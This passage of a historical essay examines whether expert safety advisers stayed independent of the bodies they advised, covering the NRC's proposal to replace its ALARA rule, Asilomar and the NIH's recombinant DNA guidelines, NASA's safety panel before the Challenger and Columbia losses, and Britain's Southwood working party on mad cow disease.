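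The complaint about a missing stopping point is fair, but the NRC could also address it by writing a price such as $5,200 into the rule. The agency considered clarifying ALARA but decided that a clarification would not last. Its new dose levels are instead meant to ensure that nobody exceeds the limit, and a company safely under it would no longer have to ask whether a cheap improvement was worth making.

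That makes the limit itself more important. The NRC says that in 1991 it set the limit for workers so that their risk of fatal cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries, which is Starr's method again. The agency was largely following the 1977 recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which had made that comparison assuming that average doses would be about a tenth of the limit. ALARA helped keep average doses low. On the linear model, a worker who received the full annual limit of 5 rem would have a roughly 1 in 350 chance of dying from that year's dose.

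Nieh told reporters that he did not expect existing reactors to change much, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). He expected the rule to help designers of new reactors because they would know what shielding and materials they needed. Those choices would fix workers' doses for decades. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the agency for upholding the scientific consensus, but said the rule would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money.

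The NRC estimates that the industry would save only about $9.5 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase of about 1,800 person-rem a year in the total dose to workers and the public would cancel out that saving. On the linear model, an increase of that size would cause about one extra death from cancer a year.

On 18 September Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that fund the NRC, wrote to Nieh to ask for the analysis behind the change (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They wanted the scientific basis for replacing ALARA, any estimate of the effect on the workforce's collective dose, and ten years of exposure records for comparison. Nieh had said the dose limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let some workers exceed an annual limit if their average over several years stayed low enough, and would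 let companies apply for higher public limits in particular cases. Murray and Kaptur asked him to justify the averaging and to state how high the public limits could go. They also requested every formal dissent by NRC staff and the ACRS's letters on the president's programme, and asked what results would make the agency restore a rule it had removed.

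## 1973 to 1982: gene-splicing scientists advise on their own research

When biologists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, the people who advised the American government on the dangers were largely the ones doing the experiments. The ACRS, by contrast, was separate from the reactor companies.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that takes in this DNA copies it whenever it divides, so one cell can soon produce billions of copies of, say, a toad gene.

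Concern about gene splicing began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning in 1971. He intended to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson was also a participant, since he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981.

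In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that left cut DNA with sticky ends, so that pieces from different organisms would join. Those present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The academy put Berg in charge, and he picked the rest of his planning group. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

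The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Two of them, Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, perhaps had the most to gain from the method. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause, although no law required it.

### Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. They had invited people who were doing or considering such research, people the session chairs chose, and experts who could help assess the hazards. Berg settled the final list. A few participants came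 from companies, including Merck and General Electric.

David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened the meeting by telling the audience that if they could not agree, there was no one else to turn to. Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, told them the same day that the government would decide in the end.

The participants knew a great deal about genes but much less about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal disease, asked one panel for a show of hands from anyone with experience of organisms that could cause an epidemic. Its members sheepishly admitted that they had too little. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) accepted the point, stating that molecular biologists would need help from specialists in bacterial infection and ecology.

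The organisers did not know how dangerous the experiments were, so they matched the strength of containment to the estimated risk. For experiments of minimal risk, scientists had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. High-risk work required air locks, showers and lower air pressure than outside, so that air leaked in rather than out. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, also argued for biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers deferred a few experiments, such as those with toxin genes or with more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful. They expected to revise the containment levels as they learned more.

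This was a sensible way to resume research under uncertainty. It also turned almost any worry about an experiment into a question about which room and which bacterium to use, and biologists were the natural people to answer it.

The scientists did listen to one another. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wrote a minority report on his own because he wanted his panel to insist on weakened carriers for experiments with animal viruses. A day later the panel issued a revised report that endorsed such biological containment. In the final vote, only four or five people raised their hands against the provisional statement, and the opposition came from those wary of strict rules. They included Joshua Lederberg, who feared that the recommendations would harden into law, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without such detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer,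 one of the organisers, had already asked Watson what had changed in six months.

### What the organisers left out

Baltimore excluded biological weapons from the agenda in his opening remarks, although he said gene splicing was possibly the most potent technology ever for making them. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, reports that one panel had urged a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. The organisers dropped the proposal. Baltimore explained that participants disagreed about whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about free inquiry. Berg's compromise was that some experiments should not be done with "the type of containment available today".

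The organisers had some excuse, because governments had already negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the meeting. But before the meeting, the Soviet Union had begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. Better containment cannot protect against someone who means to release a microbe. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had campaigned against such weapons and isolated an early DNA-cutting enzyme, would have been an obvious person to raise the subject. Cobb found no sign that anyone had considered inviting him.

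The meeting's programme listed "ethical and legal concerns", and a panel of lawyers spoke on the third evening, but they dealt mainly with regulation and with who would pay if someone fell ill. GMWatch (2025), a campaigning website critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's judgement that the meeting excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses, and looked at "the means, not the ends".

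People had debated these questions before. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) traces debates over cloning and the genetic modification of people back to the 1960s. When Berg presented his planned experiment at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued over its ethics until midnight. Cobb quotes the journalist John Lear as saying that Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards, but Lear got other details of that evening wrong and may be wrong about this too.

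Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter calling for the pause to continue until the public could take part. Participants received copies but never formally discussed it. The summary statement mentioned commercial use in only one sentence, as a source of possible problems "in the longer term". Yet Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method three months before the meeting, and Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976.

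If a four-day meeting had tried to decide the future of warfare and human heredity, it would probably have settled nothing. Berg later gave a less flattering reason for handling the matter among scientists. *Trust in Science*, an article about gene editing, quotes him as writing that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

### The NIH committee

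The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes its members as mostly professional biomedical researchers. Several had been at Asilomar. The NIH paid for recombinant DNA research and did some itself, so it both promoted and regulated the work, much as the AEC had with reactors.

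In the summer of 1975 the committee backed draft rules that were looser in several respects than the Asilomar statement. The draft came from a group under David Hogness, who was cloning fruit-fly genes himself. Dozens of biologists signed a protest, and in December the committee adopted a stricter version. The protesters were researchers too, so having a stake in the work did not make everyone lenient. They could object only because the committee had let outsiders see what it was doing.

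The NIH guidelines of June 1976 set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. They also graded bacteria by their ability to survive outside the laboratory. For the middle grade, no more than 1 cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA alive under natural conditions. A 10-litre culture may hold about 10 trillion cells, so if all of them escaped, this standard would allow 100,000 survivors. Larger cultures could leave more survivors, and the NIH banned most experiments above 10 litres.

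The NIH could withhold grants from a university that broke the rules, but it had no such power over companies. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none of them.

In December 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, enlarged the committee to 25 members and drew roughly a third of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health. That month's revision of the guidelines exempted some classes of experiment and lowered the containment required for many others. From January 1980, scientists could do most experiments in the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* at P1. In 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell, both members by then, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee at first favoured the idea, but after public comment it voted to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH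 money. The version issued in April 1982 nevertheless left most of the remaining oversight to local committees.

### The evidence for relaxing the rules

Most of the early work used *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had been growing since the 1920s. Anderson and his colleague William Smith had presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids, small rings of DNA, to other gut bacteria. In June 1977 specialists in intestinal infection, the experts whom the organisers of Asilomar had said they needed, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that nobody was likely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident. Some participants objected that the published summary sounded too confident, because K-12 might still pass its new genes to hardier strains.

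Biologists also discovered in 1977 that many genes of higher organisms contain stretches that the cell must cut out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot cut them out, so bacteria given a random piece of human DNA were less likely to make anything harmful than people at Asilomar had feared.

Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH ran the most direct test with their colleagues Mark Israel and Hardy Chan. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even a tiny dose leaves antibodies in the blood. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, they inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and put the plasmids into a weakened strain of *E. coli*, an experiment the 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do. They fed the live bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and later tested the animals for antibodies.

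None of the mice that received the bacteria became infected, and neither did mice that received the purified plasmid. But when the team cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmid and injected it, mice became infected. This showed that the viral DNA still worked and that the bacteria had failed to deliver it.

In a companion experiment, the team carried the viral DNA in a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A single copy again caused no infection. Two copies joined end to end infected some mice when the team injected the phage or its DNA, though much less efficiently than polyoma. Rowe and Martin thought the results reassuring, since even this deliberately dangerous combination was far safer than the natural virus. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* that the double copies had shown a new way for a virus to reach an animal, and that one virus could not represent all the others.

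Both readings are fair, but the results weigh more against the fears of 1974 than for them. The signatories had worried that bacteria might spread viral DNA through a population, but live bacteria did not infect a single mouse, even when injected. The case is weaker on who did the judging, because Rowe supplied important evidence and was also a member of the NIH committee. His critics could at least argue from his published data. The papers came out in March 1979, two months after the first relaxation took effect, so the committee had begun to loosen the rules either on thinner evidence or on results it knew about informally.

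### The citizens of Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting the university, called public hearings. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* records that eminent scientists were on both sides at the hearings. The city council then stopped the work for three months and set up the Cambridge Experimental Review Board to judge the research's possible "adverse effects on public health".

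The board consisted of local residents with no stake in a laboratory, including a former mayor, physicians, clerical workers, neighbourhood leaders and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar sympathetic to Science for the People. They worked like a jury and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. Scheffler quotes their claim that they were never influenced by the "empathy factor", the worry that scientists would lose grants or leave.

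They could ask about matters that molecular biologists had mostly ignored, such as where a laboratory stood and who lived next to it. Vellucci wanted to know why anyone would put a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most densely populated cities. But the board decided that the "philosophical issues" were beyond its task, so its agenda on ethics was hardly wider than Asilomar's.

In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory staff. The council put these recommendations into an ordinance that also banned P4 work and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city was forbidding research that he wanted to do and that the NIH allowed. The extra rules therefore restricted some research, but the residents had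 reached a conclusion close to the experts'.

This is good evidence that the experts' answer did not depend on their stake in the research. Krimsky in particular had every opportunity to dissent. The evidence is not conclusive, because the board learned its biology from biologists and started from rules the NIH had already written. Non-experts who hear from only one kind of expert may adopt that expert's categories without noticing, although the board did at least hear experts who disagreed.

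The city later changed its views for reasons that had little to do with biology. By 1982, when a new company called the Genetics Institute wanted to move to Cambridge, Vellucci had become interested in jobs and taxes. He privately told the company's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company there. In June of that year, a technician at another company, Biogen, poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and Biogen's president had to take samples from the sewers while city officials questioned him. Companies soon preferred a town with settled rules to one where residents might protest after their buildings were finished. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had their own rules.

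### Why the scientists agreed

Krimsky served on the NIH committee as one of its new public members before publishing *Genetic Alchemy*, his history of the dispute, in 1982. He and the historian Susan Wright argue that treating genetic engineering as a problem of laboratory safety kept researchers in control of it. Wright's *Molecular Politics* compares American and British policy and stresses competing interests. She argues that the science alone could not have dictated when to relax the rules, because much remained uncertain throughout. Commercial hopes and a political climate hostile to regulation also pushed governments to relax them.

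The British case partly supports her argument. Britain's advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy. The two countries' policies then converged as worries about foreign competition grew. But both countries were also receiving new evidence in those years, so either competition or the evidence could explain the convergence.

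Participants replied that they had tested their fears and found them exaggerated. They could cite the 1975 summary statement, which had predicted that this might happen. When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he regretted raising the alarm, he answered, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do" (quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*). *Pathogen Security*, an article on laboratory rules, counts it as a success that scientists could update the guidelines quickly and avoid restrictive legislation. Wright and Krimsky would agree that the scientists avoided legislation, but they dispute whether that was good for anyone else.

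The selection of participants best explains why the 1975 meeting considered such a narrow question, because the organisers chose mostly people who worked on recombinant DNA and told them what not to discuss. Evidence better explains what followed, because the scientists began by restricting themselves, relaxed the rules mostly as results came in, and reached conclusions that infection specialists and a sceptical citizens' board largely shared. Contact between advisers and developers explains little, since they were already the same people. It might have changed the opinions of the lay members who joined the committee after 1978, but nobody seems to have compared their early and late opinions closely enough to tell.

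Judgement of the risk of laboratory accidents remained independent, in large part because of people outside the NIH committee. Asilomar's organisers had not asked for an independent judgement on weapons or on genetically changing human beings. In 1982, seven years after Asilomar, a presidential commission addressed the ethics of human genetic engineering in *Splicing Life*.

### What the safety record can show

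No one has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA from a laboratory. If a million experiments made no one ill, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of illness was below about 3 in a million per experiment, provided that the experiments were alike and someone would have noticed an illness. If the experiments all used weakened bacteria in sealed rooms, that figure would be a poor guide to the risk from ordinary bacteria on an open bench.

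The safety record after 1982 is more informative than the record before it, because scientists were working under much looser rules. It is strong evidence that most of the accidents people imagined in 1975 were unlikely, but it does not cover deliberate misuse, which the people responsible have reason to hide. Nor does it show that the pause was foolish, since nobody could have known beforehand that the accidents were unlikely. Fredrickson wanted any judgement of Asilomar to exclude both the later safety record and the technology's later benefits.

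More than 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, roughly twice as many as in 1975. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists regulators, social scientists, artists and undergraduates among the attendees, and biological weapons among the themes. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) writes that anyone who uses insulin should be grateful for genetic engineering and for Asilomar, since engineered microbes now make the drug.

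Hurlbut (2025) argued in *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science*, that Asilomar's real legacy was a model in which scientists govern themselves. He wrote that this model protected their autonomy for a while but eventually produced "reactive distrust". The angry hearings in Cambridge fit his description, although the city's later welcome for biotechnology companies fits it less well. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke at the 1975 meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that worry about the dangers had prompted it, but that most of the scientists there were more excited by the research itself.

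## 1986 to 2003: safety advisers at NASA and on mad cow disease

Unlike the scientists who advised on gene-splicing, two later groups of advisers had to account for a disaster. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed safety at NASA, the American space agency, which ran the space shuttle and decided when it was fit to fly. In Britain, the Southwood working party advised ministers on how mad cow disease, then new, might affect people. Official inquiries later collected the internal papers and questioned those involved, so outsiders can compare what the advisers knew with what they recommended.

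### The seals in the booster rockets

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the company. At each joint between segments, two rubber O-rings had to stop burning gas from escaping. Each ring was about a quarter of an inch thick and twelve feet across. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the rings tightly into the gap between the segments. Tests in 1977 showed that the pressure also bent the metal and briefly widened the gap.

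After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one ring by about a twentieth of an inch. No gas should have reached the rings. Similar damage appeared on several later flights. The engineers adjusted the putty that shielded the rings from the heat, and the shuttle kept returning safely. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, this apparent success led NASA to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

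On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people in three places held a conference call on whether to launch the shuttle Challenger the next day. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports an overnight forecast of 22 degrees Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber seals in the booster joints would stiffen in the cold and fill the gap too slowly. They advised against launching below 53 degrees, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Marshall's managers attacked their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. After the break, Thiokol's managers recommended launching. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

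The engineers had better evidence than they presented. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven of those flights had damaged rings in the joints between segments. The damage occurred on all four flights with joints at 63 degrees or colder and on only three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would have damage was about 1 in 250. But the engineers concentrated on the flights with damage, one of which had taken place at 75 degrees, and the pattern was hard to see without the other flights.

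### How damage became normal

After the Challenger disaster, many people concluded that NASA's managers had hidden safety violations to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about a decade examining the records and rejected this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers mostly followed the rules and that the mistake grew out of ordinary engineering work. People gradually came to accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones had done no harm, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

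The process begins when engineers find an anomaly, such as an eroded ring, report it as a departure from the design and analyse it. At Thiokol they traced some of the erosion to holes in the putty and tested how much a ring could lose and still work. A ring with 0.095 inches missing still held in the laboratory, and they calculated that a flight could remove at most 0.090 inches. They reported that the risk was acceptable, and this conclusion went up through a series of formal reviews to senior managers, who accepted it. Erosion within the calculated limit then became the new baseline. When the next booster came back with a damaged ring, the engineers compared it with earlier damaged rings rather than with the original design. Only worse damage counted as a surprise and led to another analysis, which could raise the baseline again.

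None of these steps is foolish. Vaughan told Times Higher Education in *Risk in the rules* that many things that looked suspicious in hindsight were "normal practice in aerospace engineering". No ground test could reproduce all the forces on a shuttle, so engineers had to learn partly by flying it. They probably saw accepting the erosion as changing their minds in response to evidence.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, explained the flaw in that evidence. NASA had found that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. Erosion in flight had reached about a third of that depth, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, Feynman (1986) compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge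 still stands, but it has no safety factor because it was designed not to crack. Nobody understood the erosion well enough to rule out deeper erosion on the next flight. Feynman also noticed that the standards in NASA's flight reviews tended to loosen over time, a tendency Vaughan named in her book ten years later.

Critics have accused Vaughan of being too kind to NASA. *The Cog in the Machine*, a review of her book, argues that her own evidence shows the agency engaging in "mission adventurism" and ignoring outside warnings. The critics have a point about the last six months before the accident. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew. By then Marshall had made the seals a formal constraint on launching, which it waived for every flight that followed. Vaughan's account fits the earlier years much better, because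 Thiokol's engineers, including some who objected the night before the launch, had repeatedly recommended flying with the flaw.

### One in a hundred, or one in 100,000

Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end with the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers told him roughly 1 in 100, while managers told him 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

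The two groups worked for the same organisation on the same machine, so their evidence cannot have differed a thousandfold. The engineers' estimate was also closer to the record of past flights. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public from stray rockets, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable.

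If the risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing one in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been about 22 per cent, nearly 900 times as high, so the accident was evidence for the engineers' figure over the lower one. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet in 2011.

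The blog Laboratorium (2003) reprints the passage in which Feynman tried to explain the managers' figure. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success so that it would keep paying. Or they may have believed the figure, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers. Managers who believed it would repeat it sincerely to every committee that asked. An outside adviser would find this harder to deal with than deliberate deception, which he might expose by asking for the calculation behind the figure.

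### NASA's outside advisers

NASA at first left most judgments about safety to the builders. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of a second shuttle in 2003, reported that the agency's central safety office had disappeared from its organisation charts by 1963. Contractors and project offices then ran their own risk assessments in a "loose federation". After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967 during a ground test for the first crewed Apollo mission, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to give NASA independent advice. NASA's administrator appointed its members, who could number up to nine. The panel published its findings in annual reports, whereas the early advice on reactors and bombs had been kept secret from the public.

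The panel did not identify the danger of the O-rings before Challenger. Before she wrote her book, Vaughan examined the reasons in a 1990 article, *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control*, which compared the panel with NASA's internal safety offices. The internal staff could find out more, but their money and rank depended on the organisation they were checking. At Marshall, for example, the head of safety and quality reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware. The presidential commission found that NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety and reliability, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Nobody invited a safety officer to the telephone conference before the launch.

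The outside panel had more freedom but less information. Its members worked part-time, with a small staff, and had to consider almost anything in NASA that might be dangerous. They relied on the agency's briefings to decide where to look. Once managers had accepted O-ring erosion as normal, they had little reason to put it at the top of a briefing. This normalisation of deviance thus also limited what the outside advisers heard, even if nobody meant to deceive them.

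The number of known hazards also made the panel's task harder. By 2003 NASA had waived its usual safety requirements for 3,233 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. If nine members had divided the waivers equally, each would have had about 359 to review, and they also had to consider the space station. Such a panel can comment sensibly on budgets, staffing and schedules, but it will find a particular faulty seal only by luck or if someone points it out.

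The panel did make one relevant criticism in its 1984 report, cited in *The Cog in the Machine*, when it warned NASA's leaders that the shuttle was not yet "operational", meaning able to fly routinely. The warning was correct and contradicted the agency's public claims, but it was so general that NASA could carry on without answering it. The presidential commission thought the panel's efforts were not specific or urgent enough to have prevented the accident.

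### The loss of Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on its way home, killing its seven crew members. Sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing. The original design allowed no debris to strike the shuttle. Yet foam had come loose on more than four-fifths of the 79 flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and the agency had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. A few days after the accident, shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore held up a large piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan remarks that Dittemore's predecessor might have said the same of O-ring erosion before Challenger.

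In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, and that managers had not obtained them. It also found that the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for resources. The board proposed an independent technical authority, with its own budget, to control the safety requirements and any waivers. According to a history published by NASA (2006), the board treated the social and technical causes of the accident as equally important, partly at Vaughan's urging. She describes her work with the investigators in *NASA Revisited*. The board's agreement with her theory is therefore not wholly independent confirmation, although the history of the foam is persuasive in its own right.

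In April 2002 the advisory panel's former chairman, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety. He was thinking mainly of ageing equipment and postponed improvements, and he said he did not fear for the next flight. Two days after the accident, the New York Times reported that NASA had earlier removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants. Some of those removed thought NASA wanted to silence their criticism. NASA said it wanted younger members with more current skills. Both explanations may be true, but the remaining members could see that the agency they criticised had the power to replace them.

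FlightGlobal reported that the investigators and Congress also criticised the panel for its lack of influence. All nine members and two consultants resigned on 22 September 2003. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that this would leave NASA and Congress free "to revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission", according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). Some members were also frustrated that NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough, according to *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003). NASA Watch quotes Representative Ralph Hall's complaint that the panel's advice had "rarely been heeded".

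NASA (2003) announced a new nine-member panel and a new charter in November. Two of the members who had resigned kept checking how NASA carried out the investigators' recommendations, according to Aviation Week's *Two NASA Safety Panel Members Who Resigned Still Advise on Shuttle*. So neither they nor NASA seems to have thought that their competence was the problem. The former members could reach and publish unwelcome judgements, but they lacked the information to make them specific and the power to make NASA respond.

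### A new cattle disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle and is always fatal. British officials acknowledged the first cases in November 1986. They soon established that cattle caught it from feed containing the ground-up remains of other animals. BSE closely resembled scrapie, a disease of sheep, and belonged to the same family as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal brain disease in humans.

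The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had to both promote farming and protect people from dangerous food, much as the AEC had both promoted and regulated reactors. IRGC (2018), an organisation that studies how institutions manage risk, suspects that these conflicting duties helped incline the ministry towards optimism. Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, who study science policy, report in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000* that the ministry tried for more than a year to keep news of the disease to itself, largely because it feared for beef exports.

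Meanwhile, farmers were selling most of the visibly sick cattle for human food. In February 1988, senior officials proposed slaughtering these animals and compensating their owners. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that this would have cost about £1.5 million for the roughly 1,200 cases known by mid-1988. Replacing almost the entire national herd, the only certain way to eliminate the disease, might have cost £12–15 billion. The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, rejected the officials' proposal. He asked what savings would pay for it and thought it would hurt exports.

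Officials advised ministers that they would need the support of the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, to leave sick cattle in the food supply. Acheson first heard about BSE in March 1988, about sixteen months after the ministry had recognised it. He insisted on an expert committee.

### What the Southwood working party decided

The government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party of four and advise on the implications of BSE. The other members were a virologist, a neurologist and a veterinary scientist. All were distinguished, but none specialised in this family of diseases, and they got much of their information from the ministry's own laboratory. Their remit was wide enough to cover almost any measure that would protect people.

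At their first meeting, on 20 June 1988, the advisers on mad cow disease contradicted the minister by insisting that sick cattle should no longer enter the food supply and that farmers should receive compensation. Their assessment on this point was plainly independent. The government gave way within a day, after the ministry's officials had failed for four months to get the same measures.

The Southwood Working Party reported in February 1989 that the risk to people from BSE appeared remote. It relied mainly on a comparison with scrapie in sheep. People had eaten sheep from infected flocks for at least two centuries, and nobody had found evidence that they caught a brain disease from it. If BSE was scrapie in a new host, it would probably be just as harmless to people. The working party expected that cattle would not pass the infection on, and that the epidemic would fade after perhaps 20,000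 cases.

Scientists could have challenged the comparison at the time, because nobody knew whether BSE came from scrapie. Even if it did, BSE might not infect the same animals as scrapie, since experiments had shown that passing a strain of scrapie through a new species could unpredictably change the range of animals it infected. The American authorities had been more cautious about scrapie itself. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that in the mid-1970s the US Department of Agriculture decided to keep sheep with scrapie out of human and animal food, partly because it was concerned about a possible link with CJD.

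The Southwood group's report called it "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health", but warned that if this assessment was mistaken, "the implications would be extremely serious". The warning matters as much as the estimate, because someone who heard only that the risk was remote would have no reason to spend anything on precautions. If a remote risk means 1 chance in 100, and an extremely serious outcome means 100,000 deaths, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which would justify spending a good deal.

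The working party's advice did not quite follow from its own warning. Cattle can carry BSE for years before they look ill, and nobody could test a living animal for it. The group advised makers of baby food to leave out certain cattle organs, but it recommended no such rule for everyone else's food.

### Reassurance without the warning

Over the next few years, ministers and officials often quoted Southwood's conclusion but seldom mentioned his warning. In May 1990 vets found a similar disease in a domestic cat. Cats do not catch scrapie, so this suggested that the comparison with sheep might be wrong. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and Acheson said that everyone could eat British beef safely.

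By then the government had a standing committee, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which told officials in May that nobody could justify saying there was no risk to humans. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that Gummer nevertheless assured MPs on 7 June that British beef was "perfectly safe" and that the science on this was clear.

The ministry also altered what the advisers wrote. SEAC drafted a paper for the chief medical officer saying that some of the organs still on sale had occasionally shown low levels of infection, and that no scientist could guarantee absolute safety. Officials in the two departments suggested changes, and the official who sent the result to ministers assured them that the "most potentially inflammatory pieces" had gone.

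Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think these assurances then became an obstacle to cheap precautions. Inspectors told the ministry in 1990 that slaughterhouse workers were contaminating meat from cattle heads by opening the skull before cutting the meat off, and suggested reversing the order. Ministers had qualms about the practice too, but officials talked them out of a new rule because it would revive public debate and lead to demands for more. The assurances also reached the people who were supposed to apply the existing rules. When inspectors made surprise visits to slaughterhouses in 1995, they found 48 per cent breaking the rules on removing dangerous organs. A representative of the inspectors explained that they had got the message that there probably wasn't a problem anyway.

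### Advice the ministry would accept

In 1996 Southwood told *New Scientist* why his group had not recommended banning all cattle brains from food. "We felt it was a no-goer," he said, because the ministry already considered the group's proposals revolutionary. The crisis had broken by then, so he had reason to present the omission as realism instead of misjudgement. But his explanation is easier to believe because it did him little credit.

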